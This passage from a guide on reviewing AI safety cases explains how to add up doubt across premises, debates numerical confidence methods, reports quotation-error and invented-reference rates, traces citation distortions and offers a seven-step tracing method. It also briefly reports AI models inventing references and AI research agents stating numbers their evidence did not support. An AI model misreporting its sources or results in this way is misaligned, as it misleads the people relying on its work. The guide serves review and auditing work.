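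The NTSB said that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so it is not a finding about who or what caused the crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby blame Boeing, which they think followed neither the spirit nor the letter of established safety rules, and weak oversight by the FAA. They conclude that assurance methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture. They may be right about Boeing as a whole, but for this premise the NTSB also found a fault in the guidance, and a manufacturer that followed the rules more closely could have made the same mistake.

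### Adding up the doubts

Once the list is complete, some simple arithmetic helps to decide where to spend time. Call the conclusion C and the premises P1 to Pn, and suppose that the premises together are enough to establish C. If C is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So:

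P(C is false) ≤ P(P1 is false) + P(P2 is false) + … + P(Pn is false)

Bloomfield and Rushby use the sum of the doubts in the premises as an upper limit on the doubt in the conclusion, where doubt in a claim is one minus one's confidence in it. The premises don't have to be independent, but together they must be enough to establish the conclusion, so the sum has to include any unstated ones. If a company overlooks a way its model could help attackers, the sum of the remaining doubts doesn't limit the doubt in the conclusion.

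Suppose that a reviewer of the website case has these doubts:

- 1% that attackers need exploit code
- 1% that the company releases the version that it tested
- 2% that the model cannot write exploit code
- 5% that the model gives no other meaningful help
- 8% that the forecast holds

The doubt in the conclusion is at most 17%. It would be about 16% if the premises failed independently and the conclusion failed whenever any of them did. If the reviewer investigates the forecast and reduces the doubt about it to 1%, the limit falls to 10%. Removing all doubt about the three safest premises instead might take far longer and would lower the limit only to 13%.

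The reviewer should also consider how long each check takes. Suppose investigating the forecast would take three days and remove seven percentage points of doubt, while half a day's work could cut the doubt about other kinds of help from 5% to 1%. The reviewer should do the half-day's work first, because it removes more doubt for the time spent.

However, a check may not reduce a reviewer's doubt. Suppose the reviewer has 8% doubt about a forecast, and a check would lower it to 1% if it went well but refute the forecast if it went badly. The reviewer should then expect the check to go badly about 7 times in 100. If they expect it to go badly less often, they should have started with less than 8% doubt. The purpose of the check is to catch the wrong forecasts before the model is on the website.

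The company can also lower the doubt by claiming less. If it promises to repeat the tests every month and withdraw the model when the results get worse, the forecast has to hold for only one month at a time. But the promise adds premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. For the claim to hold, the developer had to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, update the safety case within five days, and take the system offline within one more day. The estimated confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%.

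The doubts in that example add up to 115%, which is not a useful figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that the probability given for each later step is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The right calculation is therefore to multiply the steps' probabilities of success. On those estimates, the developer would have about a 22% chance of meeting the deadline.

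Small doubts add up in a big case. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report, every claim rests on four others, and the reader has 1% doubt about each item at the bottom. Doubt could then be as high as 4% one level up, 16% at the second level, 64% at the third and 100% at the fourth. This limit depends only on the doubts at the bottom, not on the shape of the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report no longer recommends the sum of doubts as a general measure of confidence. Modern aircraft are far safer than such calculations would suggest, partly because their systems contain a lot of redundancy and correct small faults within moments. But the report still recommends the sum as a supplementary warning, because it rises sharply when one premise is weak or there are many premises, which helps a reviewer decide where to investigate.

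It also guards against dismissing small doubts one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks software for faults, where a person has to decide whether each warning is a false alarm. Ten such decisions might be acceptable where a hundred would not, even if no single one is a concern. Similarly, a case with a hundred citations may be too doubtful overall even if each citation looks nearly certain.

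### Two lines of argument with one source

Authors often support an important claim with two separate arguments, so that the claim still has support if one fails. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%.

Now suppose that both lines rely on the same dataset, that the dataset is faulty 5% of the time, and that a faulty dataset defeats both. Each line still fails 10% of the time overall. When the dataset is sound, which is 95% of the time, each line must therefore fail for its own reasons with a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. The chance that both fail is:

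0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

With the shared dataset, the chance that both lines fail is about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent lines, although neither line looks any worse than before. A third line based on the same dataset would barely help, since the chance that all three fail would still be about 5%. But if the reviewer checked the dataset and cut its chance of being faulty to 1%, the chance that both original lines fail would drop to about 1.3%. When several arguments share a source, a reviewer usually gains more from an hour spent checking it than from working on another argument for the same time.

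How the supporting claims are related can matter more than the confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of three supporting claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. If the main claim needs all three, and nobody knows how they are related, confidence in it may be as low as 55%. If the three remove doubts about the main claim independently of one another, confidence in it is 99.7%. If they all remove the same doubts, it is 90%, because the two weaker claims add nothing.

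Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied this problem in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They imagined a safety system that had to fail less than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. One leg of the argument was a series of tests in which an "oracle" decided whether the system had behaved correctly. The other leg was a formal check that the system met its written specification. They modelled the outcome a regulator would hope for, in which the system passes every test and the formal check.

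The two legs look very different, but an error in the specification could undermine both. It would make the formal check meaningless and would probably lead to a faulty oracle. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. This is a real improvement, though smaller than the tenfold reduction in the independent example above. Littlewood and Wright note that studies of backup systems have found true independence extremely hard to achieve, and they warn against assuming that two legs that each give 90% confidence together give 99%.

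They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable. In an invented example from AI testing, a model has failed a set of hacking tasks, and the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the testing software was broken. The reviewer is 99% sure that the model lacks the skill if the software worked, but only 50% sure if it was broken, so overall confidence is about 94%. The testers then use the same software for a second set of tasks, and the model scores exactly zero. Broken software would always produce a zero. With working software, even a weak model would score zero only 40% of the time, because it would usually solve an easy task or two. The chance that the software is broken therefore rises to about 22%, and overall confidence falls to about 89%.

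Littlewood and Wright do not say how often such reversals happen when real experts judge real systems. The more common danger is overestimating how much support a second leg adds. A reviewer can guard against both problems by asking what the two legs have in common.

The reviewer should run the removal test on sources as well as premises, crossing out one source and every premise that depends on it, then looking at what is left. In the website case, suppose that the outside laboratory borrowed its tasks from the public benchmark, and that the forecast used earlier models' scores on the same benchmark. A fault in the benchmark's scoring could then take away the forecast and both pieces of evidence about the model's present ability, which the list of premises would have shown as three separate items.

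A shared source may not appear in the citations. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report describes a computer that has to keep its tasks from interfering with one another's use of time and memory. The two requirements are separate, but the core of the operating system may enforce both. A reviewer should therefore record the data, method and people behind each source, and look for repeats.

### Whether to put numbers on confidence

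Somebody has to supply the numbers for this arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for supplying them partly because a yes-or-no judgement can miss differences in confidence. An argument can stay sound when the evidence for it weakens a little, but readers should then be less confident in it, and a number can show the difference. Numbers can also help engineers decide how much evidence a less dangerous system needs, and show which parts of a case reduce confidence in the whole.

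Both words and numbers can mislead, and Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives an example of each. Officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look too small.

A further use for numbers is in comparing the doubt in an argument with the risk that the argument is about. The 2025 report gives this formula:

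overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if the argument is wrong

The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a yearly risk of one in ten million. Suppose that a safety case puts the risk just below that limit, but readers see a 10% chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A reader who knew only that the doubt was "low" would probably not see this.

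The main criticism of numerical confidence came from NASA. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. They found that the inventors mostly supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, and that only two had tested theirs on people. One ran an experiment with 31 master's students. The other surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but their agreement doesn't show that it does.

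Graydon and Holloway then made small changes to the inventors' examples and looked for absurd results. One technique gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when the user was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When they cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, the technique still gave 86%. Another technique used a questionnaire to rate how trustworthy a list of hazards was. A list made by two completely incompetent engineers could have earned a very high rating if they had worked separately and kept records of their training.

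A third technique gave a case with 21 hazards a score of 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence they rated at only 0.05, the score fell only slightly, to 0.765. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079. A developer could therefore have raised the score by dividing up the hazards differently.

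Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples showing that nine of the twelve techniques could give implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for constructing a counterexample. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2022, and repeated in 2025, that Graydon and Holloway had shown that "all the proposed methods" could give implausible results. The original paper does not support that claim, though the exaggeration is small and, if anything, against Bloomfield and Rushby's own interest.

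Bloomfield and Rushby mainly reply that the techniques combined two separate jobs. In their own approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is logically sound and deal with any serious objections, then calculate confidence only if the argument passes. Nobody could accept a list of hazards that they were 0.1% confident in, so that case would never reach the calculation. Even if it did, the Assurance 2.0 method multiplies by confidence in the list, so the answer would be less than 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example about dividing up hazards contrived, because a sensible assessor would adjust the confidence in each part.

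This rules out the most extreme examples, but it helps less with ordinary ones, in which a premise is doubtful but not ridiculous. Somebody still has to decide whether 60% confidence is enough to treat a premise as true. One of the new methods also averages confidence across supporting claims when they cover separate hazards, so a single weak claim can still go unnoticed among twenty strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and rely on the earlier soundness check to catch the weak claim. Some developers also probably won't adjust their numbers fairly after dividing up a hazard.

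Graydon and Holloway anticipated some other defences. One is that decision-makers need some measure of confidence and have nothing better. They answered that a number no more accurate than a verbal judgement may be worse, because readers will trust it more. Another is that calculation is at least systematic. They answered that this does not make the result trustworthy, because even a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

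They also proposed settling the matter by testing whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report contains worked examples but no experiment of this kind, and it calls the probabilities in one of its examples "plucked from the air". Practitioners don't seem eager to use these methods. In a survey of 19 practitioners that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites, no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, and the main rival methods were named no more often. The paper used Assurance 2.0 anyway, on the grounds that comparisons between parts of a case would be useful even if the absolute figures were not.

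The numbers seem more useful for deciding which premises to check first than for estimating the total doubt. Suppose that each of the reviewer's five doubts about the website case could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The doubt about the forecast is then between 4% and 16%, and the doubt about other kinds of help is between 2.5% and 10%. The reviewer can't say which of these two premises is more doubtful, but both deserve attention before the two premises with 1% doubt, which could rise to 2% at most. The total could be anywhere from 8.5% to 34%, which is far too wide a range for a board that has to decide whether to release the model.

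## Checking a citation and tracing it to its data

After picking out the premises that matter most, the reviewer opens the sources behind them. The quickest check covers one link, from the case to a source it cites, and establishes whether the source contains the claim it is cited for. Researchers call a failure here a quotation error, even if the citing author didn't use quotation marks, but they don't count clerical slips such as a misspelt name.

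### How often a source fails to support the claim

Nearly all measurements of quotation errors come from medicine. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had compared a total of about 32,000 quotations with their sources. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong. Major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, made up 8.0% of all quotations. For example, some authors stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors made up 7.8% of all quotations, such as writing of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

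A further 5.3% were secondary quotations, where the cited document only repeats a claim from somewhere else. Many researchers count these as errors even if the claim is accurate, because a reader who opens the document won't find the data. (The three categories add up to more than 16.9% because not every study measured all of them.)

Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy between 1984 and 2022. The apparent improvement since their 2015 review, which put the total error rate at 25.4%, comes from how errors were counted. Many of the original studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, which inflates the rate because authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the older studies gave 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction,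 left out secondary quotations where possible, and got 14.5%. About two thirds of those errors were major. The two reviews draw partly on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Error rates also varied widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study of the same kind to find a rate between 5% and 46% for all errors and between 2% and 26% for major ones (95% prediction intervals). Knowing where a paper appeared doesn't narrow these ranges much, since prestigious journals had only slightly lower error rates. The studies mostly examined original research articles, and rarely reviews, editorials or unpublished reports. Checkers also have to use some judgement, although they agreed fairly well in the seven studies that reported agreement. Baethge and Jergas think their estimate is more likely too low than too high,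 partly because many studies recorded only the first error in each quotation.

Figures from other fields are similar. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 81.2% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals were accurate, and another that found errors in 25% of 250 citations in leading science journals.

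Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for AI research. The nearest thing is a remark in *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) that an earlier analysis of computing education papers found authors misrepresenting the conclusions of work they cited. A reviewer who applies the 8% figure to an AI safety case is therefore assuming that AI researchers cite about as carefully as medical researchers. They might do worse because they publish quickly and often cite work that no journal has reviewed, or better because most of their sources are free to read. DeepMind's "expert consensus" shows that serious errors happen, but we can't estimate a rate from one case.

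If the medical figures applied, a safety case with 100 citations would contain about eight serious errors, though anything from two to 26 would be unsurprising. Most would probably not affect the conclusion much. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the message of the paper they appeared in, 74% were of intermediate importance, and 5% were negligible. This is a good reason to start by finding the premises the conclusion depends on most.

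### Invented references

Sometimes the cited work does not exist, often because a language model made up the reference. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, three chatbots, none of them the newest, produced 300 references on neurological intensive care. Of these, 28.3% matched no publication, and 55.0% were at least partly inaccurate.

Far fewer invented references reach finished papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real works are always missing from the databases, so the researchers measured how much the share of unmatched titles had risen since before chatbots. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.39 percentage points on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91 points on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Assuming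 the trend continued after August, they estimated about 147,000 invented references in all of 2025 across the four collections they studied.

Rates per paper are higher than rates per reference, because each paper has many references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports invented citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 such papers at three language technology conferences over two years. According to Denny and colleagues, 20 of these were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Denny and colleagues also confirmed three invented references at the main computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

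Peer review does not reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Software can look for invented references, but it raises a lot of false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems ranging from a wrong identifier to a work that nobody could find. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones.

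False alarms matter more when invented references are rare. Suppose the most sensitive tool checks 1,000 references, four of them invented, which is about the rate on arXiv. It would probably catch all four, but at the same false-alarm rate it would also flag about 505 real works, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. For a safety case with a hundred references, it is simpler for someone to look up every title by hand, which takes about a minute each. An invented reference is a serious finding if the safety case depends on the premise it supports.

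On these figures, invented references are still much rarer than major quotation errors, at about four in 1,000 compared with 80 in 1,000, although the numbers come from different fields. Confirming that every reference exists rules out invented references but doesn't catch quotation errors.

### How well language models check citations

Language models can also do the more useful job of comparing a claim with its source. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,453 citations, mostly from machine-learning papers, each with the relevant passage from the cited work. About a third of the citations were correct. The rest contained errors, most of which the researchers or the makers of earlier datasets had planted. The models had to label each citation as correct or choose one of nine error types.

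Liu and colleagues report that the models, when allowed to reason first, scored 95% to 98% on the simple question of whether a citation was correct. This doesn't fit their own breakdown by category, where the models' F1 score (a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms) for recognising correct citations was only 0.78 to 0.86. With a score of 0.86, a model could have been right about at most 92% of these citations. The higher figures are not safe to rely on until somebody explains the difference.

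The models were much worse at naming the type of error, with average F1 scores of 47% to 60% across the ten labels. They easily recognised passages unrelated to the claim, but had more trouble when the claim was broader than the evidence or only partly supported by it. They also tended to silently correct a wrong name or garbled term before judging the citation.

The errors that matter in a safety case are often this subtle. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built from astronomy and physics papers, includes planted errors that leave the altered sentence reading well. One removes the words "several leptonic channels" (some of the ways in which particles can annihilate) from a result, making it a result for all channels. Another raises a cited figure of 14.3% by 2.2 percentage points.

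Newer systems may do better. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper. Over three runs, their AI citation checker caught all of these errors and flagged none of the unchanged citations. But this was a small test of the researchers' own tool, and a citation to the wrong paper is fairly easy to catch.

A checker also needs to confirm that a number in the source refers to the same thing as the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents and describes 53 numbers that the evidence did not support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a single run that the agent's paper described as an average. A word search would have found all 47 and made the claims look sound.

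In practice, someone also has to find the relevant passage, which Liu and colleagues supplied. Giving the model more of the source may not solve this. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of adding material from a source's full text. The best was to select the sentences most similar to the source's abstract, which worked better than supplying the whole text. That method could easily leave out a limitation stated in the methods section. For now, a reviewer can reasonably use a model to sort a hundred citations into likely good and likely bad, but should personally read the source for every premise the safety case depends on.

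### How a belief can outgrow its evidence

An accurate citation can lead to a document that has no data of its own and only cites another source. The reviewer then has to follow the citation chain, the sequence of documents from the claim back to the original data.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the citations behind an entire belief. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in the muscle fibres of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. He collected every paper he could find that discussed this claim, which came to 242 papers with 675 citations between them. At least 200 articles treated the protein's role in inclusion body myositis as likely or established.

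The evidence was much weaker than this suggests. The four most authoritative papers with data all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had results that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones.

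Greenberg named several ways that citations had distorted the evidence. A *dead end* is a citation to a document that does not contain the claim. Nine of the 37 citations for a related claim, that the protein appears before other signs of damage, were dead ends. *Transmutation* occurs when a hedged claim becomes a firm one through citation alone. One of the original papers said that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before the damage.

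*Amplification* is the spread of a claim through documents that add no data. Most of the growth in this network came through review articles, which summarise other people's work. Nearly two thirds of the citation paths ran through a single review.

Authors can also change the meaning of what they cite. Three papers cited one study as confirming the claim, although it had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

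Greenberg did not test whether the claim about beta amyloid was true. He studied only one belief, in his own specialty, so his percentages can't be applied to other fields. But the distortions had practical effects. He examined nine successful applications for research funding that discussed the claim and found selective or distorted citation in eight.

### Counting citation paths

Greenberg counted 220,553 citation paths in his network that supported the belief. A path is any sequence of citations that leads from one document to another. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B.

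The number of citation paths grows quickly when many documents cite the same review. Suppose a review cites four experiments, and ten later papers cite the review. Those 14 citations create 54 paths: ten from the later papers to the review, four from the review to the experiments, and 40 from a later paper through the review to an experiment. Ten more papers citing the review would bring the total to 104 paths, but the evidence would still be the same four experiments.

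One misreading can therefore spread far. Over ten years, the three citations that wrongly described the study of five patients as confirmation grew into 7,848 paths. Counting paths helps a reviewer see how a claim spread and which documents spread it, but not how well supported the claim is. To judge support, the reviewer should count the separate sets of original data at the ends of the paths.

### Two numbers about irrigation

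Authors often write that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced both numbers through about 3,700 documents from the past six decades. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the numbers contained original data.

Puy and colleagues found the same distortions as Greenberg. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, which the report does not contain. One author gave 23 citations for the 70% figure. Eight were dead ends, two led to documents that gave no source, and none of the 23 led, even indirectly, to original data. Another author turned "40–45% of the world's food" into a plain 40%. Some authors also changed the meaning. One paper cited a study for the share of the world's *food* that comes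 from irrigated land, when the study had measured the share of *calories*. Others confused water withdrawn, some of which flows back into rivers, with water consumed, which doesn't.

Puy and colleagues report that 60–80% of all citation paths lead to documents without supporting data or without the number, but the formula in their methods section counts documents rather than paths. It divides the number of documents with at least one chain leading to a dead end by the number of documents in the network. A second calculation does the same for chains that end in an unsourced claim, and the two results are added. A document with both kinds of chain would count twice, and it would still count if another of its citations led to good data. The true share of documents with no route to any data could therefore be higher or lower than 60–80%. The finding that so few of the cited documents contain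 data does not depend on this calculation.

The data at the end of a citation chain may still be poor. The most cited source for both numbers was Aquastat, a database run by the United Nations' food agency. For irrigated grain, it covers 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and most of its values have been carried forward since 1995. A reviewer who stopped on reaching an official database would have missed these problems.

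### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioid painkillers. The letter drew on the records of nearly 40,000 patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. It did not address people who take opioids at home for months for back pain or arthritis.

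Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, examined how later authors had used the 1980 letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, they found 608 citations up to March 2017. Of these, 72% presented the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that its patients had been in hospital. CBS News quotes one author who wrote that patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

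A reviewer who only checked whether the letter reported a low rate of addiction would have passed most of these citations. The letter did report one, but authors citing it left out the setting and used the rate to support claims about a different setting. The equivalent in an AI safety case would be citing a test of a model with no internet access as evidence about the same model with a web browser.

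The original data also had weaknesses. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases, including some that doctors discovered only after patients had gone home. He also called the letter the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers convince doctors that addiction was not a concern. He may be right, but a citation count alone can't show this because it doesn't measure what doctors read or why they prescribed.

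### When every citation is accurate

Checking each link won't reveal evidence that an author left out. In *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, Leng (2018) looked at reviews from 1969 to 1984 on whether people with heart disease benefited from changing the fat in their diet. Only one of the four relevant trials had favourable results. Of the 28 reviews that interpreted the trials as supporting the diet, 23 cited only the favourable trial. Someone who confirmed all of those citations could still have got the wrong impression of the evidence.

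Looking for critical papers helps, but an auditor also has to read them, because authors sometimes cite a paper for the opposite of what it found. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, studied three papers that criticised the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. Of 613 articles that cited these papers, 468 treated the effect as real and only 40 rejected it. In 404 of the articles, the authors cited the criticism as if it supported the effect. A long list of citations after a claim may therefore include some of the best-known criticism of it.

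### Errors along a chain

Small changes can add up over several links. Suppose that the company in the website example wants to support its premise that an untrained attacker needs exploit code. Its safety case cites an industry report, which cites a review, which cites a study of past attacks. In this invented chain, no author changes very much:

| Document | Claim |
|---|---|
| Original study | In 41 of 60 attacks with a known method, the attackers used exploit code |
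| Review | Most attackers use exploit code |
| Industry report | Attackers generally need exploit code |
| Safety case | An untrained person cannot carry out an attack without exploit code |

The original study contradicts the safety case unless all 19 other attackers were trained. A reviewer who compared only the last two rows might have noticed some exaggeration but would not have known about the 19 attackers.

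The medical error rate gives a rough idea of how often a chain like this goes wrong. If 8% of citations contain a major error, 92% don't. A chain of three citations is free of major errors only if all three are, and if the errors are independent the chance of this is:

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.78

About 22% of such chains would therefore contain at least one major error. With six citations the figure would be about 39%.

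The errors may not be independent. An author who misreads one source may be careless with others, and a popular claim may be cited carelessly at every stage. Without assuming independence, the figure for three links could be anywhere from 8%, if the errors always occurred in the same chains, to 24%, if they never did. The error rate is a bigger source of uncertainty. At the ends of Baethge and Jergas's prediction interval, 2% and 26%, the figure would be about 6% or 59%. None of these figures includes minor errors, and the table shows that several small exaggerations can do as much damage as one large one.

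### Why a misquoted claim may still be true

A quotation error removes a reason to believe a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. The author may have attached the wrong reference to a well-established fact, or misread a source that was itself wrong. Baethge and Jergas also say that a wrong quotation does not automatically invalidate the claim or the paper.

Both irrigation numbers had spread through poor citation, so the citations alone would not have shown which was closer to the truth. Puy and colleagues recalculated both from all the data they could find, allowing for the uncertainty in each dataset. For water, 95% of their simulations gave a share between 70% and 85%, so the usual figure of 70% may be a bit low, but irrigation does take most of the water. For food, they estimated the irrigated share of wheat and maize, and 80% of the simulations gave less than 40%.

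After finding a quotation error, a reviewer should record the premise as unsupported and return to the removal test. If the conclusion depends on the premise, the developer has to supply better evidence or withdraw the claim. The reviewer should not declare the system unsafe because of a bad reference, or accept the premise because it sounds plausible.

An author can accurately quote a source that is wrong, so the last step in tracing a claim is to look at how the original researchers got their data.

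### How to trace a claim

A reviewer can trace a load-bearing premise in seven steps.

1. Write down the claim exactly as the argument needs it, including any number, the system or people it describes, the conditions, and how certain it has to be.
2. Confirm that the cited work exists, and open the version that the case cites. Check whether the publisher has corrected or retracted it.
3. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim, and record where it is. If a search for the obvious words fails, try synonyms, tables and appendices before calling the citation a dead end.
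4. Compare the passage with the claim. Look for changes in what the authors measured, in whom or what they studied, in the size of the number and in the strength of the wording.
5. Work out whether the document produced the claim or took it from somewhere else. If it cites another source, open that source and repeat the steps from the second onwards.
6. At the original data, read the methods as well as the summary. Check the size of the sample, what the researchers left out, and whether their own tables support their conclusion.
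7. Search for later work that cites the original, especially failed attempts to repeat it, and for studies of the same question that the case does not mention.

The fourth step should always refer back to the claim in the safety case, because comparing each document only with the next can hide a gradual change, as in the table above.

A citation chain may also be longer than it looks, because authors sometimes learn about a study from another source but cite only the study. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* calls this an invisible triangular citation. If a safety case cites an original experiment but repeats a mistake from a well-known summary of it, the author probably read the summary, and the reviewer should check the author's other citations to original experiments more carefully.

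When a case gives several references for one premise, the reviewer should start with the one most likely to contain data. One reference that can be reliably traced to good data is enough to support the premise.

### When to stop

Tracing ideally ends when the reviewer has found the original data and compared them with the claim. The reviewer then judges whether the data are good enough and whether the finding applies to the system in the safety case.

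Many chains end before they reach any data. If the reviewer reaches a dead end, a claim with no source, or two documents that cite each other, that chain does not support the premise. The reviewer can reasonably spend a few more minutes looking for the right source, because the developer may have cited the wrong paper. After that, finding one is the developer's job. A reviewer who spends a week repairing the argument has less time to test the rest of it, and may become reluctant to criticise the repaired version.

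Some citation chains end in a document that the reviewer can't open. This happened in 11% of the paths that Puy and colleagues followed, and it is likely to happen often with AI developers' internal reports. A premise that depends on such a document is unverified, but it may still be supported, since the data may well exist. The reviewer should ask for access and, if the developer refuses, state in the review that the premise rests on the developer's word.

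A reviewer can also stop when no finding would change the decision. This happens when the safety case would hold without the premise, or when the source is so poorly suited to the claim that even perfect data would not support the claim.

The remaining citations are worth a spot check, which Baethge and Jergas recommend for editors, peer reviewers and ordinary readers. Suppose that a case has 100 citations and eight contain major errors. If a reviewer picks 20 at random and checks one link for each, the chance of finding at least one of the eight is about 84%. If only two citations contain major errors, the chance falls to about 36%, so finding none in the sample doesn't show that the rest are free of them. But if the reviewer finds several among the 20, that is a reason to check many more citations and to trust the author's paraphrases less wherever the source is unavailable.

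## What a benchmark score can support

When a reviewer traces a premise about what a model can do, the chain often ends in a benchmark score. In the website example, the company claims that its model cannot write working exploit code. Suppose that the reviewer opens the cited report and confirms that the model solved 4 of the 100 tasks in a public benchmark. The citation is accurate, but the company still needs five more premises to get from "the model scored 4%" to "the model cannot write working exploit code":

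1. The items are correct, so that good answers pass and bad ones fail.
2. The model had not seen the items or their answers in training.
3. The test setup drew out the model's ability.
4. The tasks measure the ability named in the claim.
5. The result transfers to the use that the safety case covers.

If the case leaves these out, the reviewer should add them to the list of premises. With 10% doubt about each, the doubt about the claim could be as high as 50%, even if nobody disputes the score.

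### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. Three software developers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a much worse result. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve over 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The most common fault was that the tests required details missing from the description. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name,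 although the description didn't give that name and a correct solution didn't need it.

The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. It represents 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the engineers did not audit the other 362 problems. Problems whose tests accept wrong answers would mostly be among those 362, because models tend to pass such tests.

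OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the tests were too lenient rather than too strict. The best models had already reached 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks on either count, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. A reviewer therefore can't correct a score by assuming that models fail every broken task.

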